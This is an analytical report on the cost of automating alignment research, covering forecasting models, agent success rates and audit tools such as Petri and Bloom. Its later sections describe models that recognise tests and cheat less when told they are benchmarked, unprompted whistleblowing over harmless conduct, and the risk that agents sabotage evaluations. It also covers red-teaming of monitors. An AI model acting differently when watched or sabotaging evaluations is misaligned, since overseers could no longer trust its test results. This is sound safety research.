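# Estimating When AI Becomes Cheaper than Human Researchers for Alignment Work

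## The question and the two kinds of model used to answer it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, calls the problem unsolved and says developers have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably do what they should. Until recently people did nearly all of this research. AI agents, which are language models that run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of it.

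The question is when an AI system becomes cheaper than a human researcher for a given piece of alignment work. This matters because researchers are scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to follow them, so time spent on well-specified problems takes researchers away from vaguer ones that need human judgment. A funder who knew the date could decide whether to spend next year's money on salaries or computing.

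### What alignment researchers do

Much of alignment work is experimental machine learning. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a slow loop in which a researcher proposes a method, runs the experiment, then checks that the fix holds in new settings and has not damaged the model's general abilities.

Evaluation means building tests for bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues, for example, built a test set for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. The set disguises harmful requests in three ways: with a string of adversarial text, a role-play persona and a rewording. A model that has learned to spot only one disguise will fail on the other two. Someone also has to write the scoring rule for each test and check that it measures the intended behaviour.

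Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. Apollo Research red-teamed the automated monitors that watch coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Apollo's staff planted failures of varying severity in real records of agent activity and measured what the monitors missed.

Interpretability analysis studies a model's internals. One method that Wen and colleagues describe trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on pairs of inputs with the two answer options swapped. The method searches each layer for a direction that behaves like "true versus false", without using any correct answers. An AI agent devised this use of the probe.

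Method development produces new ways to train models. Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This setup stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Their score runs from 0, when the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, when it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23.

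That last task is outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score the result and accepting it takes little human judgment. Plenty of alignment work can't be graded this way. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical research, which resembles normal science, from conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about the answer. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the field's main bottleneck is conceptual work, specifically turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging whether the question still captures the worry. The cost of research includes the cost of checking it, and an agent's theoretical argument might cost a few dollars to generate but take a senior researcher a week to assess. There is therefore little reason to expect AI to become cheaper than human researchers on a single date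 across the whole field.

### The cost crossing, and three events that resemble it

The fair way to compare AI and human researchers is by the cost of an accepted result, which is a finished piece of work that a competent reviewer would use without redoing it. The cost ratio is the AI cost of an accepted result divided by the human cost. The cost crossing is the moment when this ratio falls below 1, counting failed attempts, experiment compute and human review time.

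Hourly rates are a poor measure of whether an agent is cheaper than a human researcher. Chen and colleagues put an agent at roughly $4 an hour and their human researchers at $150, a ratio of about 0.03. But the $4 covers only the fee for running the language model, not the graphics processors that train the experimental models or the time people spend checking the output. The ratio also doesn't account for how many hours each needs.

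The crossing depends on price as well as ability, though people often confuse it with the moment when an AI system can first do the task. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher at the institute estimates when AI will be able to do several of their own tasks, and gives one of them even odds by mid-2028. A task counts as done when the researcher would want to use the product in practice, which is close to an accepted result but doesn't take price into account. Ability has to come first, because an agent that never produces an acceptable result has no finite cost for one. The crossing may follow the same day or years later, depending on how many attempts fail and how long the checking takes.

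Another event is AI taking over most of the work. Anthropic's figures, collected by Pistillo and colleagues, show that this is well under way. Its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code that the company merges, and between February and August 2026 the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's report on building an AI system of that name, measures only involvement. It reports that AI took part in 713 of 739 recorded tasks (96.5%), mostly in execution and reporting and much less in deciding what to study. None of these figures isolates alignment work or measures cost. A company in a race may give work to agents that cost more than people because they are faster, or keep people on a task that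 agents do more cheaply. Pistillo and colleagues add that such measures record quantity, and that their relation to research progress is uncertain.

The point at which AI becomes cheaper than human researchers is also not a prediction of when those researchers will lose their jobs. The researcher at Epoch AI says the forecast does not mean unemployment by early 2029. Africa expects senior researchers to become more valuable as execution gets cheap, because somebody must choose among the experiments that have become affordable. But Africa also advises ending funding for implementation capacity, which is less reassuring for people whose job is implementation. Hiring was still under way in July 2026, when Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models, although those jobs are closer to enforcement than to alignment research.

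### Models that forecast a cost

Economists and engineers who study technological change use two kinds of model for questions like this one. The first, called the experience curve or Wright's law, came from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published graphs of an airplane's cost against its place in the production sequence. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the graphs looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales, meaning that cost fell by the same fraction each time the number of planes built doubled. Wright had little data, fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another, but later studies found the same pattern in shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors.

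In the case Mishina studied, Boeing's B-17 bomber took 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. In the simplest curve fitted to the monthly data, labour per airframe falls by 27.9% with each doubling of output.

Why costs fall is less clear. Wright mentioned workers' growing proficiency, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more planes, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright avoided calling the result a learning curve. This caution is sensible because, as Mishina explains, total output and the rate of output usually rise together, so the data can rarely separate learning from ordinary economies of scale. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that many policymakers have nonetheless read the relationship as causal and used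 it to justify public support for young industries.

The reason agents get cheaper matters in practice for alignment research. If the price falls because the whole world uses more AI, an alignment team can wait, since its own purchases hardly matter. If agents get cheaper at alignment tasks because teams learn to set those tasks and check the results, doing more of this work now means agents will become cheaper than human researchers sooner.

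A simpler model than the experience curve assumes that cost falls by a constant fraction every year, regardless of how much is produced. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two and found that they tend to forecast about equally well, because cumulative output grows exponentially for many products. To use an experience curve, a forecaster must first assume how much will be produced, whereas the yearly model needs only a date. Both give a future cost, which the forecaster then compares with the cost of a human researcher to find when the two are equal.

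### Models that forecast a share

The other kind of model ignores cost and tracks how much of a job the new method has taken over. Its standard form comes from Fisher and Pry's *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971). Marchetti and Nakicenovic's *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979) traces the pattern to two earlier studies. Zvi Griliches showed in 1957 that hybrid corn displaced traditional seed along a similar S-shaped path in one American state after another, and Edwin Mansfield studied in 1961 how firms follow an innovator.

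Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new method has taken a few percent of the market, it will take the rest, slowly at first, fastest around halfway, then slowly again. The curve depends only on the date at which the new method holds half the market and the speed of the takeover. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reproduces their list of 17 substitutions. Basic oxygen furnaces took 10.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market they shared with open-hearth steelmaking, while synthetic rubber took 58 years to do the same against natural rubber.

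Peterka stresses that the curve describes market share, not quantity. If the total amount of alignment research grew tenfold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 10%, people would be doing the same amount as before.

### Why the two give different dates

Even with perfect data, a cost model and a share model date different events. The cost model estimates when AI and human researchers cost the same, while the share model usually estimates when AI does half the work. In Peterka's theory, the speed at which shares change depends on the difference in production costs, the investment each technology requires, and the growth of the whole market. According to this theory, a cost advantage starts the shift, and the halfway point comes some time later.

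Actual substitutions are less orderly, and Robinson (1980), in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change*, gives examples of both early and slow adoption. Plastics were still expensive when they first replaced whalebone and tortoiseshell, long before they competed in bulk with glass and wood. A technology can therefore come into use well before it is generally cheaper than the alternatives. Mechanical fruit picking stayed close in cost to picking by hand, so it spread slowly and only where labour was expensive.

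Research groups should also switch to AI at different times. A laboratory that pays $150 an hour reaches the point where AI is cheaper sooner than one that pays $50 for the same skill, so the share of the field's work done by AI rises group by group. Economists call a model in which each user switches at their own break-even point a threshold model.

Users also have to learn. In Robinson's simulations, improvements in how well a product suited and reached its buyers tended to drive substitution more than improvements in production cost. For a research team, the equivalent would be practice at writing specifications an agent can follow and at building automatic scoring. Early figures can also mislead. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that a new technology often rises fast on outside money, an "investment in faith", and slows at about 2 or 3% of the market, when it has to support itself financially.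 If an AI developer gives its staff generous access to its own agents, the agents' early share of the work might be inflated in the same way.

Laboratories may also delay using AI for alignment work for a reason that does not apply to fruit picking. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could sabotage evaluations or influence the training of its successors. A cautious laboratory might therefore keep people on such tasks long after agents became cheaper, and a forecast based only on cost would not account for that delay.

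### What an estimate needs

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experience curve or a substitution curve fitted to alignment research. The forum essay *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* comes nearest. It ranks areas of research by the expected order in which AI will speed them up tenfold, with most capabilities work ahead of most safety work, but deliberately gives no dates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) quantifies the productivity of safety research. In its scenario, moving all computing power into safety multiplies safety's share of that power by 20 but the rate of learning by only about 2.74. These figures follow from assumed judgments and, according to the paper, are not estimates.

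The raw material is thin as well. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal to track the automation of AI research in a new way, complains that forecasters extrapolate what is easy to measure and not how close AI is to doing the research. Anyone who wants a date for alignment work must therefore assemble it from parts:

1. Work out the cost of one accepted result, for people and for AI. This takes researchers' hours and pay, the agents' running costs, the compute for experiments, the proportion of attempts that survive review, and the time reviewers spend.
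2. Collect today's costs for each type of task. The best data are experiments in which people and agents did the same job and both bills are known.
3. Choose a price trend. This requires dated prices, either for a fixed level of performance or for the best model of the day. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, a figure for AI in general.
4. Fit an experience curve to a series of costs and a matching series of cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues fitted theirs to as little as six years of data at a time.
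5. Fit a substitution curve to AI's share of the work at several dates, preferably after the first few percent. A threshold model needs to know how pay and scale vary among research groups.
6. Test both kinds of model by hindcast, which means fitting them to data up to some past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. AI's own record is too short for this, so the test needs long histories of other technologies; Lafond and colleagues used 51 products and technologies.
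7. Compare the error bands, the ranges within which each model places the outcome with a stated probability. Their width depends on how erratically costs have moved, how many observations went into the fit, and how far ahead the forecast reaches.

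## Working out the cost of one accepted result

The human cost is simpler to calculate. It is the hours worked times the full hourly cost, plus the cost of compute for experiments. People also fail, and colleagues review their work, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of failed attempts and review for both humans and AI.

### What an hour of human research costs

Job advertisements give a first figure for researcher pay. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year in San Francisco, plus equity and benefits. Another version of the advertisement offers $315,000 to $340,000. Over 2,080 paid hours a year (52 weeks of 40 hours), these salaries work out to about $151 to $240 an hour.

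Employers pay more than the salary. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), benefits made up 30.0% of what private employers in the United States spent on compensation in June 2026. Dividing the salaries by 0.7 gives a crude estimate of roughly $216 to $343 an hour. The 30% is an average over all private industry and is probably too high for well-paid researchers, because health insurance costs about the same at any salary. But the estimate leaves out equity, office space and managers' time. Researchers also spend paid hours in meetings and on hiring. If that takes a quarter of their time, each hour of research costs a third more.

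Junior researchers cost less. Anthropic pays the fellows in its four-month safety research programme a stipend of $3,850 for a 40-hour week, or about $96 an hour. It also provides about $15,000 a month for compute, or $87 an hour, so an estimate based on the stipend alone would miss nearly half the cost.

Over 80% of the fellows in the programme's earlier cohorts produced papers, which also gives a rough success rate for people. Four months of pay and compute for one fellow come to about $127,000, so at an 80% success rate the programme spends about $158,000 for each fellow who produces a paper. That figure leaves out the mentors' time, and it isn't the price of a paper, since some papers have two fellows as authors.

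### Counting the attempts that fail

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic formula for including the cost of failed attempts. The expected cost of one correct answer is the cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. An agent that costs $30 per attempt and succeeds one time in five therefore costs $150 per success, rather than the $30 you would get by counting only the successful run.

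A model with a lower price per token can cost more per correct answer if it fails more often. Erol and colleagues tested models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. GPT-4o mini cost less than a dollar per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge), and the reasoning model o3-mini cost more. But a correct answer cost $14.67 on average with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini. Both figures assume that a human expert takes over any problem on which the model would cost more than the expert.

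Competition problems have known answers, so checking a solution costs almost nothing. Erol and colleagues also assume that a qualified expert is right nearly every time. Research tasks rarely have known answers, and experts are rarely that reliable on them, so the cost estimate needs a separate term for review.

### One attempt, then a human

Suppose a team lets an agent try a task once. Someone reviews the result, and if it isn't good enough a human does the task from scratch. Call the human cost *H*, the inference cost (the fee for running the model) *a*, the review cost *v* and the agent's success rate *p*. The expected cost is

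*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

which is less than *H* when

*p* > (*a* + *v*) / *H*

At the rates in the study by Chen and colleagues, an eight-hour task costs $1,200 for a person at $150 an hour and $32 for inference at $4 an hour. If review takes two hours, it costs $300, and the agent is worth using when it succeeds more than 28% of the time. If review takes six hours, the agent has to succeed 78% of the time. Making inference free would lower that 78% only to 75%.

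High salaries favor the agent only slightly, because they also raise the cost of human review. In the two-hour case, the agent needs a success rate of 28% if researchers and reviewers earn $150 an hour, and 33% if they earn $50.

The inference cost has to include every hour the agent spends on the attempt. If the agent needs 80 hours for the eight-hour task, inference costs $320 and the required success rate in the two-hour case rises to 52%.

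Experiment compute also raises the required success rate. If the experiments use compute at the rate Anthropic provides for its fellows, they cost about $692 over eight hours. The human's experiments cost the same, so *H* rises to $1,892. But using the agent adds this cost to every attempt, including those that fail, so its required success rate with two hours of review rises from 28% to 54%. The required rate would be lower if a human could reuse the experiments from a failed attempt.

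Counting the cost of review for the agent but not for the human makes the agent look too expensive. If a colleague would also spend six hours checking the human's work, doing the task by hand costs $2,100 rather than $1,200. The agent then needs to succeed 44% of the time to break even, instead of 78%.

A team can also keep retrying until a result passes. The expected cost is then (*a* + *v*) / *p*, which falls below *H* once the success rate exceeds the same threshold as before. Compared with a single attempt, retrying increases both the saving above that threshold and the loss below it.

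### How success falls with the length of the task

The success rate depends on how long the task would take a human. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds on half of its attempts.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives a simple rule for other task lengths. An agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of human-equivalent work, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If so, an agent with a horizon of *h* has a success rate of 0.5 to the power *t*/*h* on a task of length *t*. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that finishes one day's work half the time finishes two days' work a quarter of the time. A long task would behave this way if it were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of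 them meant failing the whole task.

Under this rule, higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, 90% of the time on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth as long. Measurements at the time roughly agreed. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter compared with the predicted third.

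The rule converts the break-even success rate into a break-even task length. If an attempt's inference costs 3% of what a human would cost and failures can be detected for free, the agent breaks even at about 33 attempts per success, so it stays cheaper on tasks up to about five horizons long. If each attempt also needs review that takes 10% of the human's time, the agent breaks even at fewer than eight attempts, and the limit drops to about three horizons.

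Longer review also delays the date at which an agent breaks even. In the eight-hour example, an agent breaks even at a horizon of about 4.3 hours with two hours of review, and at about 22 hours with six hours of review. METR found in 2025 that horizons were doubling every seven months. At that pace, the extra four hours of review delay the break-even date by about 16 months.

### The dispute over the constant failure rate

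In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose failure rate changes with age. On this curve the success rate is 0.5 to the power (*t*/*h*)^*k*. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant; if *k* is below 1, the rate declines as the task goes on. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but nearly the same *k* as older ones.

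The forum essay *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different account, which its author says explains the data about as well. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, and doesn't assume a chain of subtasks. In the simplest version, the success rate is *h* / (*h* + *t*).

All three curves pass through 50% at one horizon, but they give different limits for when an agent is worth using:

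| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Success rate at four horizons | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Break-even length, inference at 3% of human cost | 5 horizons | 15 horizons | 32 horizons |
| Break-even length, with review at 10% as well | 3 horizons | 6 horizons | 7 horizons |

The longest limit is more than six times the shortest without review, but a little over twice the shortest with it, because few teams would pay for enough reviews to reach the range where the curves differ most. An accurate figure for review time is therefore more useful to a research team than knowing which curve is right.

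The curves also differ for very short tasks, which matters to anyone who wants to skip review altogether. According to Ord, the Weibull curve's estimate of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is a twentieth of the estimate from METR's own curve, and the data do not show which is right.

A declining failure rate on the fitted curve may not mean that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. The successes at long lengths then come mostly from the tasks with low rates, and the average curve flattens as if the failure rate were falling. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of METR's type that is not too steep can arise from such a mixture. In a simulation where every task had a constant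 failure rate, the fitted *k* was 0.53, below the value Ord reports for real agents.

An agent's average success rate can understate the cost of retrying. Imagine that an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The easy tasks take 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones take 10, so the overall average is about 5.6 attempts per success, not the two that its average success rate of 50% suggests. METR's data look somewhat like this. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when an agent ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% if they had been independent. A team that retries should therefore limit the number of attempts and hand the task to a person when the agent reaches that limit.

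Splitting a task is usually better than retrying the whole task. Under the constant-rate rule, a task four horizons long succeeds one time in 16. If inference and review together cost 13% as much as a human per attempt, an accepted result costs about twice what a human would charge. Splitting the task into four one-horizon pieces and checking each one lowers the cost to about a quarter of the human's. This works only if a reviewer can check each piece separately, and someone has to split the task first.

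Some evidence also suggests that long tasks are harder than their individual steps would imply. In four experiments on an artificial task with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and found that accuracy fell on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

### What review did to OpenAI's cost figures

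OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to report the cost of AI work both with and without review. Its tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. None of the tasks were alignment research, but the same method applies there.

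On the 220 tasks analysed, an expert took 404 minutes per task on average, which cost $361. Reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes and cost $86. The success rate was the share of comparisons in which the reviewer preferred the model's work to the human's.

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out the saving in three ways. The raw figure divides the human cost by the model's fee. The next adds review and a human redo after one failed attempt, as in the formula above. The last assumes that the expert keeps retrying until an output wins. Their figures are the human cost divided by the AI cost, the inverse of the cost ratio, so a value below 1 means that using the model cost more:

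| Model | Success rate | Raw saving | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

These models are now well out of date, but the pattern is still useful. GPT-4o had by far the largest raw saving, but it was the only model that lost money once review was counted. The break-even formula shows why. With review at $86 and human work at $361, a model had to win about 24% of the time to break even. GPT-5's fee was less than a dollar a task, so free inference would have left its figure of 1.18 almost unchanged.

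The standard for success was strict, since a reviewer can use an output without preferring it to an expert's. When other experts re-rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often chose "acceptable but subpar", and they rated only about 29% "bad" or "catastrophic". If a team had redone only the bad and catastrophic outputs, GPT-5's success rate would have been above 80%, and one attempt would have given a saving of about 2.4-fold instead of 1.18-fold. So the definition of an accepted result can matter as much as the choice of model.

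Some of the method's other simplifications also bias the estimate against the AI. Patwardhan and colleagues note that an expert would improve the prompt after a failure and review faster with practice. They also left out the time it takes to review human work. But their prompts favored the AI by containing all the context a model needed, and GPT-5 did worse when they cut the prompts to 42% of their length. In a real project someone has to write that context, so an estimate for research should include the hours spent writing it.

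### Errors that get past the reviewer

All of these formulas assume that review works. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time, so some bad outputs must get through. They also say their figures leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

About 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, or just under 2% of all its outputs. Making one attempt with GPT-5 saved about $54 a task. By a rough calculation, if review had caught none of the catastrophic errors, an average cost of about $3,000 per error would have cancelled that saving. If review had caught nine in ten, each missed error would have had to cost about $30,000 on average. Human experts make such errors too, so a complete estimate would subtract theirs.

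Retrying makes the problem worse, because each failed attempt is another bad output that the reviewer might accept. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good output and one bad output in ten. About 2% of the accepted results are bad if the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and nearly half are bad if it succeeds 10% of the time.

The same applies to automatic scoring, which makes failures free to spot. Under the constant-rate rule, an agent succeeds about 3% of the time on tasks five horizons long, the break-even length for inference alone. If the scoring program passes one bad output in ten, three-quarters of the accepted results are bad. Even if it passes only one in a hundred, almost a quarter are. So an agent working at that length is cheap only if the scoring is close to perfect. Chen and colleagues also warn that their own winning score is probably too high, because they picked the best of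 roughly 150 noisy scores.

A team can pay once for better scoring and use it across many attempts. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. Their agents then used it to score many methods. This checking is a fixed cost, so the estimate should divide it by the number of attempts it serves.

### Keeping the quality constant

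A forecaster can follow the cost of a result over several years only if the result stays the same, and in alignment research it often doesn't. An evaluation that was good enough last year may be useless now because the newest models all pass it or have learned to recognise it.

Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they chose their benchmarks. They used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. A model scoring above that range had too little room to improve, and one scoring below it might lack the ability the test required. They note that someone has to choose the benchmarks again as models become more capable.

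A forecaster can keep the specification fixed and track the cost of building last year's evaluation, or keep the purpose fixed and track the cost of building an evaluation that can still distinguish between current models. The first cost will fall quickly, but after a while no reviewer would accept the resulting evaluation. The second is the cost a research team actually faces, though it is harder to measure because the task keeps changing.

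The choice can determine whether progress is visible. Suppose an evaluation takes a human eight hours to build, the agent's horizon is also eight hours, and each attempt costs 13% of the human's cost, including review. Under the constant-rate rule, the agent succeeds half the time, so the cost ratio is 0.26. A year later, the agent's horizon has doubled, but a useful evaluation now takes a human 16 hours to build. The ratio has fallen to 0.18 for the old evaluation but is still 0.26 for the new one.

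Human costs also change with the standard for accepting a result. A human cost from 2025 and an AI cost from 2026 may be for different tasks even if both are labeled "build a jailbreak evaluation". For each date, the person and the agent should get the same task, one whose result a reviewer would still accept at that date.

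## What evaluation, red-teaming and interpretability cost with people and with AI

Anthropic describes how researchers test by hand whether a model would, for example, blackmail someone to protect its goals. They design a scenario, create the environment (tools, emails, documents and bait), run the model in it, read the transcripts and add up the results. Then they revise the scenario and start again. The safety-research project page for Petri, an Anthropic tool that automates most of this, advertises "minutes to test a new idea, not weeks".

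At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, a 40-hour week costs $6,000. That is a rough estimate of what one hand-built test costs, because the figure of "weeks" comes from a promotional page, not recorded hours. The cost recurs because tests become too easy for newer models. Anthropic notes that a test can also go out of date when its text ends up in the training data of new models.

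### What an automated audit costs

Petri uses three models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge. The researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a situation to explore. The auditor uses this to invent a user, write the target's background instructions and hold a conversation with the target, simulating the results of any tools it uses. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. The judge then scores the transcript.

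Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version of Petri, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. A full run, with up to 30 turns per seed, takes a few hours and requires "a non-trivial API spend".

According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor usually uses the most tokens because it rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor reads about 465,000 tokens over 30 turns, which costs about $1.40 at an assumed price of $3 per million. A target model at the same price roughly doubles that, and the judge adds a little, for a rough estimate of $3 per audit and $510 for 170 seeds. Discounts for text that a model has already processed could cut this by half or more. Halving the number of turns cuts the auditor's reading cost by about three-quarters.

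Reading the results costs more than producing them. If a researcher spends 15 minutes on each of the 20 most worrying transcripts, the reading costs $750 and the full run an estimated $1,260. Reading all 170 transcripts at that pace would cost about $6,400, more than the estimate for a hand-built test.

Researchers still have to read some of Petri's transcripts. Anthropic found that models in Petri's scenarios sometimes tried to report their employer's conduct even when it was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Its researchers varied the scenarios one factor at a time to work out why. Anthropic says the tool is most valuable when its scores are combined with careful reading of the transcripts.

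Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. This fits the low cost estimate but doesn't confirm it, because a company may adopt such a tool to run tests it would never have paid people to run.

### What it costs to generate a test for one behaviour

Petri explores a model broadly, while Bloom, a related tool, measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's four stages. A model first processes the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts. It then writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. An agent runs each scenario on the target model, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10.

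Gupta and colleagues built tests for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, and ran them on 16 models. They say that conceiving, refining and generating all four took only a few days. If two researchers worked for three days, the labour cost an estimated $7,200, or $1,800 per behaviour.

They ran 300 conversations for each behaviour on each model. Most were shorter than a full Petri audit, so at an assumed $0.50 each they would cost $150 per model and $2,400 for all 16. That brings the total to about $4,200 per behaviour, compared with $6,000 or more to build a test by hand.

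More than half of that $4,200 goes to running the test, and this part grows with every model tested. A hand-built test with fixed prompts is cheaper to rerun because no agent has to play the user. On these assumptions, a generated test would stop being cheaper overall after about 28 models, or somewhat later once the hand-built test's running costs are included. A team that tests one new model every few months would not reach that point before the test went out of date.

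### Whether the judge can replace a human

The savings depend on accepting a model's scores in place of a person's. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ranking with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Both had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judging prompts by studying those two models' mistakes. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, which is too few to show whether a judge is bad at any one of them.

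People also disagree with each other, so it is fairer to compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement among themselves. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which used neither Petri nor Bloom, had two people label 100 responses that a panel of AI judges had also scored. The main distinction was whether a response was permissive. On that distinction, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.71 between the panel and one person, 0.81 between the panel and the other, and 0.68 between the two people.

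The experiment had 3,600 trials. At an assumed three minutes per trial, one person would have needed 180 hours to label them all, at a cost of $27,000. Having two people check 100 trials cost an estimated $1,500. AI is already much cheaper than people for this kind of scoring.

AI is not cheaper for every kind of evaluation. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom suits subjective behaviours, such as flattery or deception, better than questions with a correct answer, such as whether code works, because the judge may not be able to tell if an answer is correct. Bloom also simulates its tools, so it can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences.

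The choice of model for the other stages also matters. In one experiment, the target had secret instructions to grow more cheerful as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the target scored only about 1 point higher than an ordinary model. When other models ran them, the gap was about 6 points. A team that chose the wrong auditor to save money would have concluded that the target had almost no such tendency.

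### How many audits it takes to answer a question

Answering a research question can take thousands of audits, even if each costs $3. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare several ways of filtering a model's training data. It ran 1,500 audits on each of five versions of the model, for an estimated total of $22,500 at $3 per audit. The average scores fell between 2.82 and 3.04 on a 10-point scale.

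The paper's own filtering method beat one alternative by 0.12 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.25. Its leads of 0.04 and 0.03 over two other versions were indistinguishable from zero. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of audits, confirming a difference of 0.04 would take about nine times as many audits, at an estimated $40,000 per version. Even then, the differences could come from chance in the training, because the researchers trained each version only once.

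Audits run by people would also be noisy, and paying people $150 an hour to run 7,500 of them would have been prohibitively expensive. Forecasters should therefore estimate the cost of the whole comparison rather than a single audit.

### Models that recognise the test

A test is useful only if the model behaves as it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Evaluation becomes more expensive because models increasingly recognise tests.

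cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. According to cheema, the report's wording leaves the true rate unclear.

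If a team threw away every such transcript, each usable one would cost 1.75 times as much at a rate of 43%, compared with 1.47 times at 32%. That would be affordable at $3 an audit, but the remaining transcripts would be a biased sample. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes clues in the environment, such as an implausible user, from clues in the task, such as giving the model unusual authority or contradictory goals. A tester can remove the implausible user, but the test often depends on the unusual authority.

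A team also can't simply adjust its scores, because the direction of the error varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

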